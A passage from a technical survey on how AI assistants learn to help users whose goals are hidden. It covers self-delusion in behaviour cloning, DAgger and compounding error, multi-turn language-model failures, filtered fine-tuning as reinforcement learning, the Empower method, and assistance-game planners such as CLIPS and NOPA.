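where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to add up to 1. The first rule, conditioning, is right for an action by someone who knew the goal. The second, intervening, is right for the assistant's own actions. It drops the factor πᴱ(a | θ) but keeps the last one, so the assistant can still learn from what its actions lead to, such as a user's objection to a red block. Fern and colleagues' procedure, in which the belief doesn't change after the assistant's own moves, already works this way. A cloned network has a single learned function from history to next action, with the unwanted factor built in.

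Ortega and colleagues also simulated a longer game with five slot machines. The expert chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The best machine paid out on 75% of pulls and the others on 25%. An imitator that conditioned on its own actions played three runs of 20 pulls, with machine 1 as the best machine. In one run it pulled machine 3 nineteen times and won only five times. In another it settled mostly on machine 2, and in the third it happened to settle on machine 1. When the imitator treated its actions as interventions, it chose machine 1 almost every time by the end of all three runs.

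The imitator learned so little from its losses because it counted its own pulls as evidence. Each pull of machine 3 counts six to one (0.6/0.1) in favour of machine 3 being the best, compared with any one other machine. If the pull doesn't pay, that counts three to one against it. Together these make two to one in favour, so each losing pull doubles the imitator's odds on machine 3.

### When the record doesn't show who acted

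A plain text predictor is very prone to this error because it receives the user's words and its own earlier output as one string of tokens, and it reads the whole string as if one informed author had written it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". The text now names Maxwell as the author, and in the training data people who named an author usually knew who it was, so the model then treats its guess as a fact.

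The same mistake can happen in code completion. If the model guesses which library a programmer wants and the programmer accepts the suggestion, the file looks as though the programmer chose that library unprompted. Accepting is the programmer's own action, so it is some evidence of what they want, but weaker evidence than if they had typed the name themselves.

A building game that logs who placed each block is safer, because an assistant that computes its belief explicitly can skip its own entries. Chat models fall in between. Markers in their input show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, so the models can learn to treat the two differently. Ortega and colleagues argue that a word from the user and the same word from the model should count as different symbols, each with its own training signal. They give no experiment for language models, and markers alone would not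 be enough. If someone who knew the goal wrote all the assistant's turns in the training examples, the model learns that assistant turns are good evidence about the goal, which is no longer true when the model writes those turns itself. Contractors who answered their own prompts for InstructGPT knew the goal in this way.

The error disappears if the demonstrator knew only the history. Then πᴱ(a | θ) is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the assistant rescales its beliefs, and the two rules agree. The difference is also small when the user's own words make the goal nearly certain. The assistant's guesses can distort its beliefs most when the request is ambiguous.

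### Compounding error and DAgger

Cloned policies can also go off course when the goal is known. The recordings cover only the situations that the demonstrators reached. Suppose a policy errs with probability ε at each step of their path, and that after its first error it is in unfamiliar territory, where it can lose up to 1 point at every remaining step. In a task of T steps, its expected loss is then at most

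ε · (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples this limit. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the policy could lose about 50 points.

DAgger, the method by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell that Song and colleagues tried on walking robots, removes the mismatch. The expert gives answers for the situations that the policy reached, the developer adds them to the training data and retrains the policy, and the cycle repeats. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) analyses such methods using a number H, the largest loss that a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over afterwards. If the policy errs with probability ε in situations that it reaches itself, its total loss is at most about εHT. With H = 2, the limit in the example falls from 50 points to 2. If a mistake cannot be repaired, H can be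 as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

Compounding error shrinks as ε does. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger adds little to cloning when there is enough data and the network can predict the expert exactly. Self-delusion persists no matter how much data there is, because the network is predicting its training data correctly. But the kind of training DAgger uses also fixes self-delusion. In what Ortega and colleagues call counterfactual teaching, the assistant acts, its action stays in the history, and the expert then shows what they would have done.

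In the wall example, the assistant guesses and places a red block, and an expert who knows the goal then supplies the next move, which is blue in 40% of cases. The assistant learns from this that the probability of red stays at 0.6 after it places a red block itself. It still guesses the colour of the next block and never asks, because the expert it imitates knows the goal and has no reason to ask.

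Recordings alone can't teach this lesson. If the recorded person placed blue and the assistant samples red, the recording doesn't show what would follow red. A continuation taken from another recording that starts with red comes from a person who wanted red. Ortega and colleagues left learning from recordings alone as an open problem and noted that it would require assumptions about what the demonstrators knew.

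Douglas and colleagues proved that a model can lose the delusion without an expert if it is repeatedly retrained on its own actions and their real outcomes, and they demonstrated this in simple games. The new data contain guesses that failed as well as guesses that worked, so a guess no longer predicts success. The outcomes are necessary because, as Ortega and colleagues warn, retraining a language model on its own text with nothing from outside to contradict it confirms the delusions.

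### Latching

Developers of self-driving cars ran into a version of this problem before anyone had a theory to explain it. Driving models trained by imitation that received their own recent actions as input tended to repeat them, for example by holding a steering angle or staying on the brake. Swamy and colleagues call this latching and trace it to the same faulty update.

The test used a version of the five-machine game where the learner gets only a noisy signal of whether it chose correctly. One learner treated its own actions as evidence, as cloning does, and the other treated them as interventions, as training with interaction does. After 2,000 steps, the second learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The first matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, with sharp boundaries between them. Where it failed, it chose a machine at random and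 stayed with it, so it was right in one game out of five.

Cloning worked over a wider range of signals when the expert was less accurate. This makes sense because each action by an expert who often errs is weaker evidence about what the user wants, so the learner is misled less when it treats its own guesses as evidence.

Swamy and colleagues proved that interaction during training brings the learner up to the expert's average reward under these conditions:

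- the hidden goal stays the same throughout the interaction;
- a long enough history eventually gives the learner the information it needs about the goal;
- mistakes are repairable, so that H stays limited;
- the learner's possible policies include one that comes to match the expert as the history grows.

The learner can interact with an expert who answers queries, as in DAgger, or only with an environment in which its behaviour is compared with the recordings. For methods like DAgger, the average loss per step is in the long run at most H times the error that remains late in the interaction. For cloning, the upper bound is the sum of the errors at every step, which always includes early mistakes. Some problems reach that bound, so no general guarantee for cloning is possible, though cloning can still succeed on a particular problem.

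For an assistant, the guarantee is weaker than it looks because it concerns an average over an interaction of unlimited length, in which any number of early mistakes eventually becomes negligible. A user who gives up after five turns never benefits. The second condition also depends on the user, because someone who silently watches a red wall go up provides no evidence that they wanted a blue one.

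A failure called causal confusion can look the same from outside. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) uses as its main example a network trained to imitate a driver. The network receives images of both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the car brakes. The light predicts braking very well in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on and doesn't start braking for a pedestrian. The same network drives well when the dashboard is covered.

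De Haan and colleagues also cite driving tests in a realistic video game. A cloned driver that saw its own recent path predicted demonstrations it hadn't been trained on better than one that didn't see its path, but it had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4, with wide variation). In the brake-light example, the network relied on the wrong clue even though the pedestrian was in plain view. Self-delusion affects even a network that draws the best possible conclusions from its training data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) fits both problems into one causal model by treating the hazard on the road as a hidden cause of the braking and the light.

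### Do language models get stuck on their early guesses?

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026, first released in 2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested how well language models handle a request that arrives in pieces. They split 90 to 120 instructions for each of six tasks, including code, database queries and school maths problems, into single pieces of information. A simulated user, itself a language model, opened with the general aim and revealed at most one more piece per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model got the whole instruction at once. Models that got all the pieces in one message scored 95% as high as they did with the whole instruction, so the splitting itself did little harm.

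Models often answered before they had the facts. In code and maths, the only tasks where the timing varied enough to compare, conversations averaged 30.9 points when the first answer came in the opening fifth and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and the instructions that drew early answers may have differed in other ways. A more direct test repeated the user's requirements. The table shows GPT-4o's average score on four tasks.

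| How GPT-4o received the request | Score |
|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, with all earlier pieces repeated | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a last message repeating them all | 76.6 |

The last message also told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. Even with every requirement in front of it, the model scored 14 points lower than when it received the same pieces without the preceding conversation. Reliance on its own earlier attempts can explain this gap more easily than forgetting what the user said. Laban and colleagues also found that answers grew longer with each attempt, as if the model were adding to old assumptions instead of replacing them.

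Later researchers deleted the assistant's messages and kept the user's. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), this raised a small GPT-5.4 model's accuracy on the database task from 56.1% to 69.2%. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), the same deletion improved all six tested models' performance on questions about videos by 2.4 to 12.1 points. The paper also found that wrong earlier replies biased later answers.

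Deleting a message removes it as evidence about the goal, much as do(a) does, but it also removes the context for what came next. A reply such as "no, the other one" means little without the message it answers. *Agentic Context Management* reports that in a customer-service test where the assistant's messages held the results of its technical checks, three models scored 68% to 79% with the full conversation and 0% without those messages. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a model's earlier replies contaminated some kinds of dialogue, but in others good replies helped it keep to the user's constraints by restating them.

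The effect also appears outside simulations. Huang, Choshen and colleagues studied logs of real chats in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026). In one chat, a user asked for code based on one data-analysis method and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its old code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the researchers removed the old reply. Over the whole sample, though, removing all the assistant's replies lowered quality slightly, so most of them did no serious harm.

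### Why these tests can't single out imitation

An assistant gets stuck on a guess by making it and then failing to drop it, and imitation is only one possible cause of each step. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the first step to training for helpfulness, in which raters penalise evasive replies, so a model learns that a provisional answer is safer than a question. They attribute the second largely to the simulated users, who rarely object when the model assumes something wrong. The model can then treat the user's next piece of information as approval of what it has done so far.

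Liu and colleagues also found the drop in a newer model: GPT-5.2 averaged 91% on four tasks with full instructions and 48.5% when the information came in pieces. The score rose to 72.6% when a second model rewrote each conversation as a single complete request. The second model followed rules drawn from past failures. In their example, one rule was to use only what the user had said and ignore the assistant's replies, which fits self-delusion at least as well as it fits their own explanation.

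Liu and colleagues also argue that better training alone can't close the gap, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. It is missing in the early turns, but by the last turn of these tests the user has stated everything. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to answer the piecemeal version as they would answer the full request. This training was itself a form of imitation, and the models recovered 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. So training can remove most of the problem, at least when the user eventually says everything.

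Nearly all the assistants in these studies were trained with both imitation and RL. If RL on a model's own outputs corrects self-delusion, as Douglas and colleagues suggest RLHF may do, models with heavy RL training should get lost less often. Yet the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did no better than the others in Laban and colleagues' tests. However, standard RLHF scores one response at a time, and RL that rewards correct answers usually uses fully specified problems. Neither necessarily includes conversations in which the model guesses wrong and the user corrects it, so we can't tell from this result whether RL on whole conversations would help. A fair comparison would start from one base model, train one copy on examples and another on reward from full conversations, and give both the same users.

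## When is imitation enough?

Suppose the developer instead records helpers who build for customers and have heard only "a wall, please". A sensible helper asks which colour, waits for the answer and then places the block. An assistant that copies these recordings learns to do the same. It earns 0.9 on average, the most anyone can earn without knowing the colour beforehand, and its training uses no reward.

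Copying works here because four conditions hold.

| Condition | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| The helper knows no more about the goal than the assistant will | The assistant averages over goals, never asks, and treats its own guesses as evidence |
| The helper helps well, which includes asking and waiting | The assistant copies the helper's bad habits |
| The recordings cover the situations the assistant will meet | The assistant has no example to follow when it needs one |
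| The assistant can represent the helper's policy | Small errors can add up over a long interaction |

### What the theory guarantees

Foster and colleagues proved how close a copy comes to its demonstrator when the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. For a helper who always does the same thing in the same situation, behaviour cloning on n independent recordings satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

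J(helper) − J(copy) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

R is the range of the total reward, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, including the helper's. With a million policies and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 140R/n, so 14,000 recordings keep the loss to 1% of R.

The length of the interaction doesn't appear in this formula, but it does appear in the limit of εT²/2 for compounding errors, because the two results measure error differently. The εT²/2 limit starts from an error rate per step and assumes the worst about everything after the first error. Foster and colleagues instead measure the share of interactions in which the copy departs from the helper at any point. This share is the same whether one follows the helper and checks what the copy would have done, or follows the copy and checks what the helper would have done. A copy that almost never departs from the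 helper on the helper's path therefore almost never reaches unfamiliar situations when it acts on its own. The result relies on using the same network at every step, as language models do. With a separate policy for each step, log |Π| grows with the length of the interaction, and the developer needs more recordings.

In the researchers' tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator's loss did not grow with the length of the task. It did grow in a task of closing nested brackets in the right order, but longer sequences there also required a more complex expert network, so the policy itself was harder to learn.

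Helpers who vary their behaviour are harder to copy. Their variation adds a term to the limit, and this term shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. Only variation that changes the expected reward contributes to the term. For example, a helper who asks some customers and guesses for others adds to it, but one who alternates between "red or blue?" and "which colour?" does not.

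Asking the expert for advice during training, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement under these assumptions. Foster and colleagues constructed some exceptions. In one, a state that the expert never visits, comparable to a question that no demonstrator asked, would reveal which of two policies the expert is following. Cloning and DAgger both miss this state because the expert never goes there, but a learner that deliberately explores can visit it and then match the expert exactly.

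All these guarantees assume that the assistant will serve the same mix of users and requests as the helpers did. If every customer in the recordings answered the helper's question, but some of the assistant's users ignore it and type a new request, the recordings contain no example of what to do next, and more recordings of the same customers won't provide one.

### When the network cannot represent the helper

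*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that can only approximate the demonstrator. When the best available policy differs from the demonstrator's by ε², measured over whole interactions, next-token prediction in some cases produces a policy whose difference grows in proportion to ε²T, where T is the number of steps, up to roughly the maximum possible. Every training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including those used in methods like DAgger. A known alternative avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical.

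A chat assistant can run into this problem if its input no longer includes the user's first message. The helper remembered that message and acted on it, so no policy that reads only the later messages can match the helper's. Rohatgi and colleagues also list privileged information, such as knowledge of the goal, as a cause.

### Choosing which conversations to copy

The guarantees compare the copy with the helper, however good or bad the helper is. Suppose half the recorded helpers ask about the colour and the other half place red without asking. An exact copy asks half the time and earns an average of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. More recordings would only bring a learned copy closer to 0.55.

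A developer who can find out how each conversation ended can instead keep only the conversations where the customer got the right colour. All the conversations with a question pass this filter, but only 60% of the guesses do, so the share of helpers who ask rises from 50% to 62.5%. A model trained to imitate the filtered data earns about 0.64. If this model then serves new customers and the developer filters its conversations in the same way, the share rises to 74%, and further rounds bring it close to 100%.

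The filter can only select from existing recordings, so it can't add questions if none of them contain any. A filter that checks only the colour would also favour asking even if questions annoyed customers so much that guessing red was the better policy.

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, used this kind of selection to teach a 7-billion-parameter language model to ask better questions. Three models take part:

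- the Questioner, which is the assistant in training, sees a task such as a request for a pasta recipe;
- the Roleplayer plays a user with a written persona that the Questioner cannot see, and answers its questions;
- the Oracle, GPT-4, sees both the task and the persona and writes a "gold" answer for that user.

For each pair of task and persona, the Questioner holds ten conversations with the Roleplayer, each with at most three exchanges. A conversation s about task t gets the score

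log p₀(g | t, s)

where g is the gold answer and p₀ is its probability under the original model. A question that brings out that the user is vegetarian makes a vegetarian gold recipe more probable, so it raises the score. The researchers keep the best of the ten conversations and have the Questioner write its own answer at the end. They then fine-tune the original model on the questions and this answer, leaving the Roleplayer's replies out of the loss. The new model produces the conversations for the next round. After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred its answers to the original model's in 72% of comparisons.

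Since the model copies itself, the demonstrator has no more information than the learner, and the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. The skill that the model lacked at the start comes from the filter. Andukuri and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on the Oracle's gold answers, which reintroduced a demonstrator with access to a persona the learner couldn't see. The model's answers then included invented details about users and were no better than the original model's. When they trained it on the questions alone, it lost the ability to answer and kept asking questions.

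STaR-GATE teaches a model what to ask better than whether to ask, because its score doesn't penalize questions and the researchers, not the model, decided how long each conversation would last.

### Is filtering already reward training?

The gold answer depends on a persona that the Questioner can't see, so the score is a reward based on a hidden goal. Only the training loss comes from imitation. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, make the connection precise. Let μ be the policy that produced the conversations, and let R(τ) be 1 for a conversation τ that passes the filter and 0 for one that fails. The expected reward of a new policy π is

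J(π) = E_μ[ (π(τ)/μ(τ)) · R(τ) ]

Because x is never smaller than 1 + log x, it follows that

J(π) ≥ E_μ[ R(τ) · log π(τ) ] + a constant

SFT on the conversations that passed maximises the first term on the right. Filtered SFT therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. When π = μ, the two sides have the same value and the same slope, so the first small training step is also an RL step. The bound becomes looser as the new policy moves away from the old one, which is a reason to collect fresh conversations after each round.

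Filtering loses some information because discarded conversations have no effect on the policy. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that training without negative examples favors a new policy close to the old one, which limits the progress from each round. GitHub describes the same limitation in *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*. SFT could show its model good edits but could not explicitly teach it what makes an edit bad, so the company added RL with an automatic grader.

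Some evidence suggests that the difference between imitation and RL matters in practice. *Agent Q* (2024) reports that filtered fine-tuning tends to do worse than standard RL at generating text, particularly in reasoning tasks. *CUA-Master* (2026), a method for training agents that operate a computer, uses repeated supervised fine-tuning on trajectories that passed a check, then switches to RL to get past a plateau. Both concern tasks with a stated goal, so neither shows how large the difference is for assistants that must infer the goal.

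### Empower copies only the predictable part

A developer can also train an assistant to imitate only part of a demonstration. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a code completion assistant to copy a programmer's text only up to the point where it stops being predictable. Their method, Empower, uses no user feedback, tests or stated goals.

The method cuts a finished program at a random position n and treats the text before the cut as the programmer's work so far. A language model π̂ then estimates how probable the programmer's next tokens were. The assistant trains on the next i* tokens, where

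i* = max { i : −log₂ π̂(ℓₙ₊₁ … ℓₙ₊ᵢ | ℓ₁ … ℓₙ) < η }

Here ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on are the tokens of the program, and η is a threshold that the developer chooses. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose total probability stays above 2^(−η), which is about 80% when η = 0.32. If the next five tokens have probabilities 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5, their product is 0.83 after four tokens and 0.41 after five, so the assistant learns to write four tokens and leave the fifth to the programmer.

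The model π̂ is the assistant before training. Its input is only the code so far, not the problem the programmer is solving, so its prediction is roughly an average over the goals a programmer might have. A high probability means that nearly everyone with this code would continue it the same way, so the programmer's private knowledge makes little difference and copying is safe. ADVISOR applied a similar test and used reward where copying was unsafe, while Empower just stops copying there.

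### The link to empowerment

The name comes from a measure of how much an agent's actions influence what happens next. *Effective* empowerment, the version behind this method, is

I(a; s⁺ | s)

the mutual information between the user's next action a and a future state s⁺, given the current state s. It measures how much one learns about the future by learning the action. If two keys are equally likely and lead to different results, it is one bit. If both lead to the same result, it is zero.

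*AvE* (2020) proposed helping people by increasing their control over their surroundings, without working out what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) used a measure of this control, called effective empowerment, as the reward for RL. An assistant trained this way helped a simulated cook score 91 points in a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked. The cook scored 69 with an assistant that moved at random and 39 with one that first inferred a reward.

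Empower turns this reward into a rule for selecting text. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the user's next action, and −log π̂ is a rough estimate of that entropy from a single sample. Predictable text therefore gives the programmer little influence over the program, so the assistant might as well write it. But Empower leaves unpredictable text to the programmer even when it has no effect on what the program does, as can happen with the wording of a comment.

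*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* proves that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment gives a lower bound on the user's average reward, but the proof does not cover Empower. It assumes that the possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, although real users want some outcomes far more often than others. It also requires a discount factor close to 1, while Empower sets the discount factor to zero.

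### How well Empower worked

Ellis and colleagues designed Empower for text written by people, but they trained on programs written by a language model. Gemma-3-27B attempted each of 4,138 competitive programming problems once, and the researchers kept both correct and incorrect attempts. In the test, the same model simulated the programmer, accepting or rejecting each suggestion and adding up to ten tokens of its own. The table shows how many of 554 new problems it solved with each assistant.

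| Assistant model | Empower | SFT on the next 20 tokens | SFT on the next 10 tokens | No training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.8% | 8.6% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 17.0% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 8.6% |

Empower and SFT used the same programs and the same loss, so the difference comes from where each demonstration ends. The paper's abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over an SFT baseline, nearly a tripling, but the detailed results show roughly a doubling on average. Only the Llama assistant comes close to the larger figure. That assistant improved most when a 70-billion-parameter Llama model played the programmer. The simulated programmer solved 28.2% of the problems with the assistant trained by Empower and 9.7% with the one trained on the next 20 tokens. Ellis and colleagues give no score for a simulated programmer working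 alone, so these results don't show whether any of the assistants was better than having no assistant.

The researchers also ran a double-blind study in which 18 people spent 15 minutes on a Python problem with each of two assistants. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. Empower also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and participants later deleted less of the text they had accepted from it.

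The study compared Empower with an untrained model whose suggestions were limited to 20 tokens, not with one trained by SFT, so it doesn't show that people prefer Empower to ordinary imitation. After a pilot, the researchers also set the threshold η to 4, which lets the total probability of a suggestion fall to about 6%, compared with 80% in the simulation.

An assistant can have a higher acceptance rate without being more helpful. Based on the averages, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, and the paper doesn't report whether anyone finished sooner. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that focusing heavily on acceptance can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted text stays in the code.

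Reward training can make a model similarly selective about when to make suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that a completion model trained with RL for the code editor Cursor made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures resemble Empower's, but the two comparisons had different users and baselines.

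### Can an assistant help without inferring the goal?

Ellis and colleagues say that their assistant does not try to infer what the user wants. It has no explicit list of goals, but its predictions depend on whatever the code so far reveals about the programmer's intentions. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a related objective that also doesn't require knowing people's actual goals, though it still requires a model of how people behave given their goals.

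The approach works well when the user can settle the uncertain choice with little effort and a lot of predictable work follows. Suppose an assistant with an 80% threshold is helping with the ten-block wall. At the start, the probability of red is only 60%, so the assistant waits. Once the user has placed a red block, the rest of the wall is predictable, and the assistant can lay the other nine blocks without asking a question or using a reward.

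If the wall is a single block, the same assistant waits while the user does all the work. It earns nothing, while an assistant that asks earns 0.9. A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. Once the user has picked up a red block, the probability of red is above 80% and the assistant places red, although asking would still earn more. Someone has to choose η, and a good choice depends on how bad a wrong block is and how much a question annoys the user, which the demonstrations don't show.

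Keeping the user's options open can also conflict with what the user wants. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that decides to have a child. The decision leaves them fewer choices of holiday, but an assistant should not try to prevent it. Other people may be worse off too. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a bystander in small simulated worlds where an assistant maximised one user's empowerment. Depending on the setup, the bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds.

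For code completion, stopping at an uncertain choice is often reasonable, because the programmer is already typing and the next few keystrokes may settle it. Ellis and colleagues prefer this to questions, which interrupt the user's work. But a programmer who is stuck on which algorithm to use gets no help from an assistant that stops just before the algorithm. Stopping also doesn't help someone who asks a chatbot for a pasta recipe, because the predictable part of the answer ends before the first ingredient, and the user wanted help choosing the ingredients.

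## How does an assistant trained on reward learn to pursue a goal it cannot see?

An assistant trained on reward can learn to ask what colour a wall should be, even if it never sees an example of asking. In one training episode it happens to ask, the simulated user answers "blue", and the assistant places a blue block and receives a reward of 1. Reinforcement learning then makes the actions that led to the reward more likely, including the question. For this to work, the reward has to depend on the user's goal, and the assistant has to try asking a few times before training has made asking more likely.

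### Helping as a one-agent problem

An assistance game has two players, but it becomes a problem for one player once the designer fixes the user's policy. Fern and colleagues describe the result as a collection of ordinary tasks, one per goal, that share the same states. Chance puts the assistant into one of these tasks, and the assistant can't see which one. The full state is the pair (s, θ), and the user's behaviour becomes part of how the world changes:

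P(s′ | s, θ, aᴬ) = Σ_aᵁ πᵁ(aᵁ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᵁ, aᴬ)

This is a POMDP whose only hidden part is the goal, which stays the same throughout the interaction. The most that the assistant can expect to earn from state s with belief b is

V(s, b) = maxₐ E[ R(s, aᵁ, a; θ) + γ V(s′, b′) ]

Here E averages over the goals in b, the user's action and the next state, and b′ is the assistant's belief after seeing what the user did. The formula has no term for learning about the user, so a question or a pause is worthwhile only if the better belief b′ leads to better actions later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about the two-player game, where the robot has a reason to learn because the reward is shared, even though learning is not written into its objective.

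Assuming a fixed user policy is a simplification, because real people adapt to their helpers. Without that assumption, the user's actions both depend on the assistant's belief and change it. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that this game can still be converted into a POMDP, but each action must then be a rule specifying what the user would do under every possible goal. With 10 user actions and 20 goals, there are 10²⁰ such rules.

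In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied assistance games in which the user and assistant interact repeatedly and both learn. Their algorithms run in polynomial time and in the long run earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the reward that the best pair of policies would have earned. They also proved that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable.

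### When a question is worth asking

In the wall example, placing the more likely colour, which has probability p, earns an average reward of 2p − 1, and asking first earns 0.9. Asking is therefore better when p < 0.95.

The threshold depends on the price of the question and on what the answer affects. If a question costs c and the assistant is about to lay n blocks of one colour at once, asking is better when

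p < 1 − c / (2n)

For a ten-block wall, the threshold rises to 0.995, because a wrong guess spoils ten blocks and the question still reduces the reward by only 0.1. If users answer wrongly 10% of the time, the threshold for a single block falls to 0.85. Discounting also lowers the single-block threshold. With γ = 0.95 and the block placed one step after the question, asking yields a reward of 0.85, so the threshold is 0.925. An assistant with γ = 0 would never ask, because the question itself only loses points.

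Watching the user can be worthwhile for the same reason. Suppose that 80% of the time, the user picks up a block of the colour they want. If the assistant waits for the user to pick up a block and then places one of the same colour, its average reward rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and it doesn't have to ask a question.

An RL algorithm has to discover all of this, though it doesn't have to calculate it. Suppose that early in training the assistant always places red, whatever the user answers. Asking first then earns 0.1 on average, while placing red at once earns 0.2, so training makes questions rarer. But the assistant can't learn to use answers unless it keeps asking, and asking isn't worthwhile until it has learned to use them. Examples from a helper who asks and then acts on the reply would show the assistant both behaviors together.

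### When the goals fit on a list

If there are only a few possible goals, a program can calculate its belief about the user's goal exactly and plan from it, without trial-and-error training. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues built an assistant of this kind, called CLIPS (*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, 2024), and tested it in a puzzle where the user wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and in a simulated home with 6 to 12 possible goals.

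CLIPS models the user as someone who plans both their own actions and the assistant's, and who sometimes says part of the plan aloud. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan and calculates how likely the user's actions and words would be under that plan, using a language model to score the words. In one problem, the user puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that it should bring three of each.

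CLIPS also treats its own actions as interventions, which prevents self-delusion. Otherwise, an assistant that had stood still so far might conclude that the user's goal needed no help.

In the gem puzzle, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for human raters and 0.29 for GPT-4V, an early multimodal model. Assistants that used only the user's words, used only the user's actions, or took the instruction literally led to plans 26% to 68% longer.

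To choose an action, CLIPS uses a shortcut called Q_MDP, which Fern and colleagues also used. It gives action a the value

Σ_θ b(θ) · Q_θ(s, a)

where Q_θ(s, a) is the total reward for taking a now and then acting perfectly for goal θ. The shortcut treats all doubt about the goal as if it would vanish after one step, whatever the assistant does, so it gives no credit for finding things out. In the wall example with a free option to wait, it values waiting at 1, asking at 0.9 and placing red at 0.2. The assistant waits, and if the user does nothing, it makes the same calculation and waits again. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant would need to plan over its future beliefs in order to ask questions.

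Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identified a class of games in which this assumption is correct. Every goal in these games has a user action that identifies it without reducing the user's reward, so a suitably designed robot learns the goal in one step. The time needed to compute the best pair of policies is then proportional to the product of the numbers of goals, user actions and robot actions. But each goal needs its own action, so there can't be more goals than user actions.

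*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a longer list of 661 household goals, such as setting a table for three. To avoid checking every goal, the assistant, also called NOPA, uses a neural network to propose 20 goals and a planner to predict the user's next 15 steps for each one. It drops a goal when the user does something outside the predicted plan, and it draws 20 new proposals when none are left or the 15 steps have passed.

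The assistant then picks a subgoal by multiplying the probability that the user needs it by the number of steps it would save, and subtracting penalties for its own effort and for disturbing the home. If it can't tell which table the user is setting, it hands over the plates instead of guessing. NOPA sped up the tasks more than any other method that had to infer the goal, but was still slower than a helper that knew the goal. The three helpers tested with people ranked in the same order as they did with the simulated user.

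Neither approach extends directly to a goal as detailed as a whole house. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that checking every goal stops working when there are too many, and a set of 20 proposed houses would almost certainly not include the right one.

In *MindZero* (2026), a model generates its own hypotheses about the user's goal as it watches, instead of choosing from a list. In the block-building test, the user wants to put together two blocks of particular colours. If the assistant decides on a goal too early, it may work towards the wrong one and have to change course, but if it waits too long, there is little left to help with.

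### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Laidlaw and colleagues designed the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, which has too many possible goals to list. A user and an assistant build a house in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Only the user can see the blueprint of the house. The user and assistant can each move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Counting each location and block type separately gives over 20,000 possible actions, though usually only a few are valid at any moment.

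The houses come from an earlier study in which people built whatever they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled some down to fit and kept separate sets for training and testing. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20.

The reward is the fall in edit distance. Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current grid s into the goal θ. Then

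R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

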